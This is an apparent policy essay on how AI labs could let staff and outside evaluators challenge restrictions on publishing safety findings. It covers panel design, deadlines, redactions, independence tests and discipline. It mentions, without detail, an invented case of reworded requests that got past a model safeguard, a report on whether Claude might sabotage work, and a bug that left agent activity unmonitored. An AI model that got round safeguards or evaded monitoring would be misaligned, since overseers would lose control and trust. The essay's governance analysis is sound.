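The closest proposal is in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which is about a hypothetical US government project to build AGI. Technical staff there could take safety disputes to a three-person panel from outside their chain of command, modeled on the panels at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends channels that try to resolve disagreements rather than ones that only inform leaders of them. The proposal concerns unsafe development, but the same panel could also hear disputes about publication.

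*Building Trust* (2024) proposes letting outsiders go to an "adjudicator panel" when they can't get a model's maker to acknowledge a safety flaw they have reported. Flaws the panel accepted would go into a public database. However, the maker could probably reject a report about a use that its documentation excludes, so a company could avoid awkward findings by describing the model's purpose narrowly.

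### Who may file

Limiting challenges to employees would keep the number of cases down, but it would exclude contractors, who do much of the testing. Section 1.8 of the US classification order covers contractors, and Hastings-Woodhouse would include them too. In *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, Whistleblowing International Network goes further and asks for legal protection for subcontractors, unpaid advisors and interns. A lab could let everyone on that list bring challenges, provided they already have access to the finding.

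Former staff know about findings they can no longer see. A lab could let them challenge restrictions on their own work for a year after they leave. They would not need their access restored, because the panel can get the material from the lab. Some would file out of spite, but the panel can dismiss weak cases quickly.

External evaluators need a contractual right to challenge restrictions. Under the agreement described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question a redaction publicly without revealing what it covers, but nobody has to decide whether the redaction is justified. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need the company's approval to publish, so they need a panel more than METR does.

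A lab can also punish outsiders by ending their access. Researchers whose accounts are suspended often have no formal way to appeal or get an explanation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Employees on work visas face a worse threat, because their employer can retaliate through visa sponsorship, as AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) warns. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting a surrogate represent the person who files a challenge, which could help a visa holder unless she is the only author of the disputed paper.

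### Grounds in both directions

The researcher in the invented case could dispute the danger, or argue that withholding part of the paper would be enough or that the reason for the restriction has expired. Her colleague on the security team could argue that the paper would help attackers, or that the people who approved it didn't know an important fact. Neither should have to prove that the people who made the decision acted in bad faith.

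The procedure still needs limits. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, gives the example of an employee who uses a company's open discussion of safety to attack her manager over something unrelated. A panel should refuse such a case. The panel also couldn't lift a restriction the government had imposed, although it could tell the lab to ask the government to reconsider.

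The lab should publish a list of acceptable reasons for a restriction. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a list that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed for redactions. Under his proposal, a lab could remove information that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but not a finding that is merely unfavorable.

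"Commercially sensitive" needs a tighter definition, because its ordinary meaning covers the 30% result, which might put customers off. The term should cover information that a competitor could use to build a better product, but exclude information that customers could use to choose between products.

### What happens while a challenge is open

A restricted finding should stay restricted while the panel decides. The harder case is a paper that managers have approved but a colleague wants stopped. The challenge is useless unless the lab postpones publication, but if every challenge stops publication indefinitely, any one person can block any paper.

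One compromise is to adapt Hastings-Woodhouse's rule for halting AI training, under which any technical employee could stop a training run at once, but a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. A challenge could delay a paper for ten days, and only the panel could extend the delay. Ten days can still make an author miss a conference deadline, so each objector should get only one automatic delay per paper unless new information appears.

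A lab can restrict publication of a finding and still share it with people who can fix the problem. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found a bug that left some activity by Anthropic's AI agents unmonitored, and that Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. When someone files a challenge about a failed safeguard, the lab should send the finding to the responsible engineers the same day.

### Deadlines

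A four-week deadline seems reasonable for most cases, with a one-week track for a danger that could hurt people sooner. Under a short deadline, panel members may have to drop other work or decide with less evidence.

The consequences of missing a deadline matter more than the deadline's exact length. As under section 1.8, an unanswered challenge should go to the appeal body, with the restriction still in force. If the appeal body also misses its deadline, the researcher could release only the passages for which her managers have named no specific harm.

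If a challenge seeks a tighter restriction and the deadline is missed, the case should also go to the appeal body. The lab could hold the paper for another week while that body decides whether to extend the delay, but any longer hold would require a written decision.

### Partial release, written reasons and precedent

METR has already reviewed a lab's redactions passage by passage. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. The public version left out five passages. METR considered what kind of material those passages contained, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for removing them were right, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

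METR found all five redactions broadly justified. It would have added "operational security" to the stated reason for one, and thought Anthropic could publish part of another with little downside. Outsiders can therefore review redactions in detail if they see the full text. A challenge panel would need the power to order that partial release, not just recommend it.

Partial release can mislead readers who don't know what is missing. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators say whether a redaction affects their conclusions. A lab could require its own authors to do the same.

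OpenAI has a precedent for giving written reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which OpenAI promises to document the decisions and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group. Employees can request a summary of the group's recommendations on a model's capabilities and safeguards, with limits for highly sensitive information. Staff who challenge a restriction should get the reasons without having to ask.

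Lawyers will worry that written reasons could end up in court. Charnock and colleagues make a similar point about board minutes and incident reports, which a company may have to disclose once it has shared them with outsiders. A panel could put dangerous details in a separate annex, but the legal risk would remain, and some panels would respond to it by writing as little as possible.

Staff should be able to read summaries of past rulings. If a panel has ruled that authors may publish an attack's success rate but not the attack itself, later authors can follow that rule and may never need to file a challenge. But a technique that was dangerous before a fix may be harmless a month later, so a ruling should stop applying when the facts behind it change.

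The lab should also publish how many people sought looser restrictions and how many sought tighter ones, how often each group succeeded, how many decisions were late, and how many challengers lost their jobs within a year. A lab with three challenges a year might have to combine several years' figures to avoid identifying anyone.

### Tests of independence

Anyone can judge a panel's independence by asking who appoints and removes its members, who pays them, whether they own shares in the lab, whether they see the full material, and who can overrule them.

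The power to remove reviewers probably matters more than the power to appoint them. An executive who chose a reviewer but can't dismiss her for three years has less influence over her than one who can replace her next week. Labs currently choose their own outside evaluators, which worries experts cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Fixed terms would help, with only the board able to remove a reviewer, and only for misconduct.

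The lab can pay the members, as long as their pay doesn't depend on how they rule. A reviewer who earns most of her income from one lab will still want it to renew her contract. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators avoid significant commercial ties to the labs they assess, and discuss a waiting period before an evaluator can join one of those labs or a competitor. Outside money for this kind of work exists. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

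Any panel of employees would have a conflict of interest if its members owned shares in the lab. AIWI notes that equity makes up a large part of pay at the leading labs. A US federal judge who owns even one share in a company must step aside from its cases. An ordinary employee also could not meet the standard for outside evaluators of Anthropic's models. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, an Italian article, reports that these evaluators must be independent of the company, for example by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it.

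A panel that sees only the managers' summary can't check whether the summary is fair. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as the lab's own senior safety staff, and an explanation whenever the lab refuses a request. A panel barred from seeing model architecture, as METR is at Anthropic, could not have judged whether Mikita Balesni's draft revealed one of OpenAI's designs. Panel members should also be able to question staff without managers present, as METR has proposed for its own work.

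A power to overrule the panel is defensible because someone has to answer for the consequences of a release. It should belong to the board, not to the executives who imposed the restriction, and the board should have to give its reasons in writing. Charnock and colleagues discuss an "exit clause" that would let a lab block an evaluator's findings and disclose only that the review took place. Such a clause might persuade a nervous lab to accept evaluators, but in a challenge procedure it would make every ruling advisory.

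### Who could sit in judgment

The table shows how five possible bodies would probably do on these tests. A well-written contract could improve some of the answers.

| Body | Who appoints and removes members | Who pays them | Shares in the lab | Access to the full material | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal panel | Executives or the board | The lab | Usually | Yes | Executives, unless the board forbids it |
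| Board committee | The board | The lab | Often | Yes, if managers supply it | The full board |
| Outside members bound to confidentiality | The lab, preferably for fixed terms | The lab or an outside funder | None, if the rules forbid it | As much as the contract allows | Whoever the contract names |
| Body shared by several labs | The labs jointly | The labs jointly | None, if the rules forbid it | Doubtful, because labs fear rivals | Each lab, unless all agree to be bound |
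| Government body | Elected leaders or officials | Taxpayers | None, if ethics rules forbid it | As much as the law or an agreement allows | Senior officials or a court |

An internal panel would be quick and well informed. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests drawing its members from an internal audit team. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues that such a team could give the board independent information and act as a trusted contact for whistleblowers. Auditors would be a better choice than company lawyers. Transformer pointed out in December 2025 that OpenAI's channels for concerns ran through the same legal team that would have to defend the company.

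A board committee can overrule executives, but its directors may lack the time and technical knowledge to review every dispute over a paper. It would work better as an appeal body with its own outside adviser. Charnock and colleagues propose sending serious, unresolved concerns to bodies such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Outside members could do better than either on pay, shares and removal. But they would take longer to understand a case and would depend on the lab for access.

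A body shared by several labs could build up experience and treat similar cases alike. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that outside experts would have fewer conflicts of interest than employees in overseeing how a lab uses its models internally. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI companies, could provisionally take on that oversight. If a shared body handled disputes over findings, each lab would have to trust an organization that its competitors help fund.

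Antitrust law is a further obstacle, because competitors that agree on what each will publish and when may also be agreeing to slow one another's research. A shared list of qualified reviewers seems safer than a joint decision-making body, because each reviewer could work on one lab's case without telling the other labs about it. The labs would still need legal advice before setting up the list.

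A government body would have no profit to protect, and some of its staff could read classified information. But governments have their own reasons to prefer secrecy. For example, an intelligence agency might want to exploit a flaw before anyone fixes it. In the United States, a government order not to publish also raises free-speech problems that an employer's order doesn't. A lab could consult officials about dangerous findings without giving them the final decision.

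For a large lab, the best choice is probably a panel of one senior researcher from another team and two outside members, with appeals to a board committee. The researcher can explain how the lab's systems work, and the outside members hold a majority of the votes.

### Objections to outside reviewers

The labs worry most about leaks. In October 2026, Reuters reported fears that evaluators working inside the companies could take secrets to rivals. Attackers have also stolen a key that gave METR some of its access to public models, and later probed METR's systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its precautions, such as requiring staff to use approved devices and letting them see transcripts only from models they have permission to study.

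A small panel should add little to a risk that already exists. Suppose that 40 employees can see a finding, and that each independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^40, or about 3.9%. With three panel members and two people on appeal, it is

1 − 0.999^45 ≈ 4.4%.

This assumes that outsiders are as careful as employees. The lab can reduce any extra risk from outsiders by having them read the material on its own computers in its offices. Reuters says labs and evaluators have discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators at work. The lab should not copy this measure, because a panel can hardly discuss an executive's decision freely with that executive's staff in the room.

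Competitors could also gain from what a panel releases. If a paper explains a new way to make models safer, they can use it for free. A lab may reasonably want a few months' advantage from such work, but that is a weak reason to hide a danger, especially one that competitors' models may share.

Some reviewers will lack expertise. The people who know most about AI safety often have past or present ties to a lab, and Charnock and colleagues say that excluding all of them would be impractical. A former employee could therefore serve if she declared her ties and held no shares. The panel could also ask specialists for advice, as the biosecurity board did with the bird flu papers.

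If the panel rules after a model's release, users will already have relied on the wrong figure. The one-week track would help prevent this, and the panel could order the lab to add a correction to anything it has already published.

### An illustration, from filing to partial release

The dates and rules in this example are invented. On Monday, April 5, 2027, the researcher whose reworded requests got past the model's safeguard challenges the ban on her paper.

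| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 5 | She files, and the engineers responsible for the safeguard receive her 500 requests |
| April 12 | Her managers list the passages they want withheld and the harm they expect from each |
| April 19 | The panel hears from her, from her managers, and from a security expert who argues for the full ban |
| April 30 | The panel rules, three days before its four-week deadline |
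| May 14 | The two-week period for appeals ends, and neither side has appealed |
| May 17 | She publishes part of the paper |

Her managers' list includes the 500 requests and the explanation of how she reworded them, but not the two percentages. The panel lets her publish the percentages, the number of requests and the scoring method. The paper may say only that a second version of the test gave a different result, because even the word "reworded" would give attackers a hint.

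The explanation of the technique stays restricted until the engineers have fixed the safeguard. If they haven't finished by July 30, the panel must review the restriction again. The requests stay restricted with no end date, but two external evaluators may use them on the lab's computers to check her result. The paper must state that readers can't reproduce the 30% figure from its contents.

She has waited six weeks and got most of what she wanted. Attackers may still guess that phrasing matters, a risk that comes with telling users that the 2% figure is unreliable.

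Suppose the panel has decided nothing by its deadline of May 3. On May 4 the case goes automatically to the board committee, which has three weeks, until May 25. The restriction stays in place. Because the researcher has lost one of her two reviews to the delay, the committee must consider the case from the beginning. It reaches the same decision on May 21, and the full board has a week to overrule it. The board doesn't, and she publishes on May 28, eleven days later than she would have if the panel had decided on time.

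If the committee also misses its deadline, she may publish the two percentages on May 26, since her managers never named any harm that publishing them would cause. Everything on the managers' list stays restricted until somebody rules on it.

A manager could try to defeat this rule by listing the whole paper. The manager should therefore have to give a separate explanation for each passage. For example, a manager who claimed that the number 30% would help attackers would have to explain how it would help them. An outside member of the panel should be able to strike out any entry that has no explanation.

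### Discipline during an open challenge

An independent reviewer should have to approve any disciplinary dismissal, demotion, suspension or loss of access for a staff member from the day they file a challenge until six months after the final decision. The reviewer could be an outsider from the same list as the panel, but not one who is hearing the challenge.

The rule needs an exception for emergencies. If security staff suspect a leak, they should be able to cut off someone's access immediately, as long as the lab keeps paying the person and tells the reviewer within a day.

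Suppose that on April 20, while the researcher's challenge is open, an automatic monitor detects that she has sent all 500 requests to a friend outside the company. Security staff cut off her access that afternoon and send the reviewer the records on April 21. The reviewer asks for her side and checks which rule she broke, how the lab discovered it, and what happened to others who did the same.

She admits sending the requests. The monitor scans everyone's messages, and the lab dismissed the last two people who sent attack instructions outside. The reviewer approves her dismissal on April 23. The rule therefore delays a justified dismissal by three days, during which she could not access any more secrets.

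Her challenge should continue without her. A surrogate can present it, and the panel can still rule on April 30. The 30% figure is as accurate as it was before she broke the rules, and the leak makes fixing the safeguard more urgent.

The reviewer might decide differently if she had sent only the two percentages to an evaluator she had permission to brief. A warning might then be enough, particularly if the lab's instructions were unclear. The lab would also have to put its reasons in writing before it acted. KJZZ reports that after OpenAI dismissed Balesni, he publicly invited the company to write to him with any specific concerns and said he did not expect it to do so.

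This rule would not have covered Balesni unless he had filed a challenge. A lab could extend it to anyone with an open safety concern, though this would give the reviewer more cases. Some staff might file just to gain protection, but those who had leaked something would get only a few more days' pay and a second opinion.
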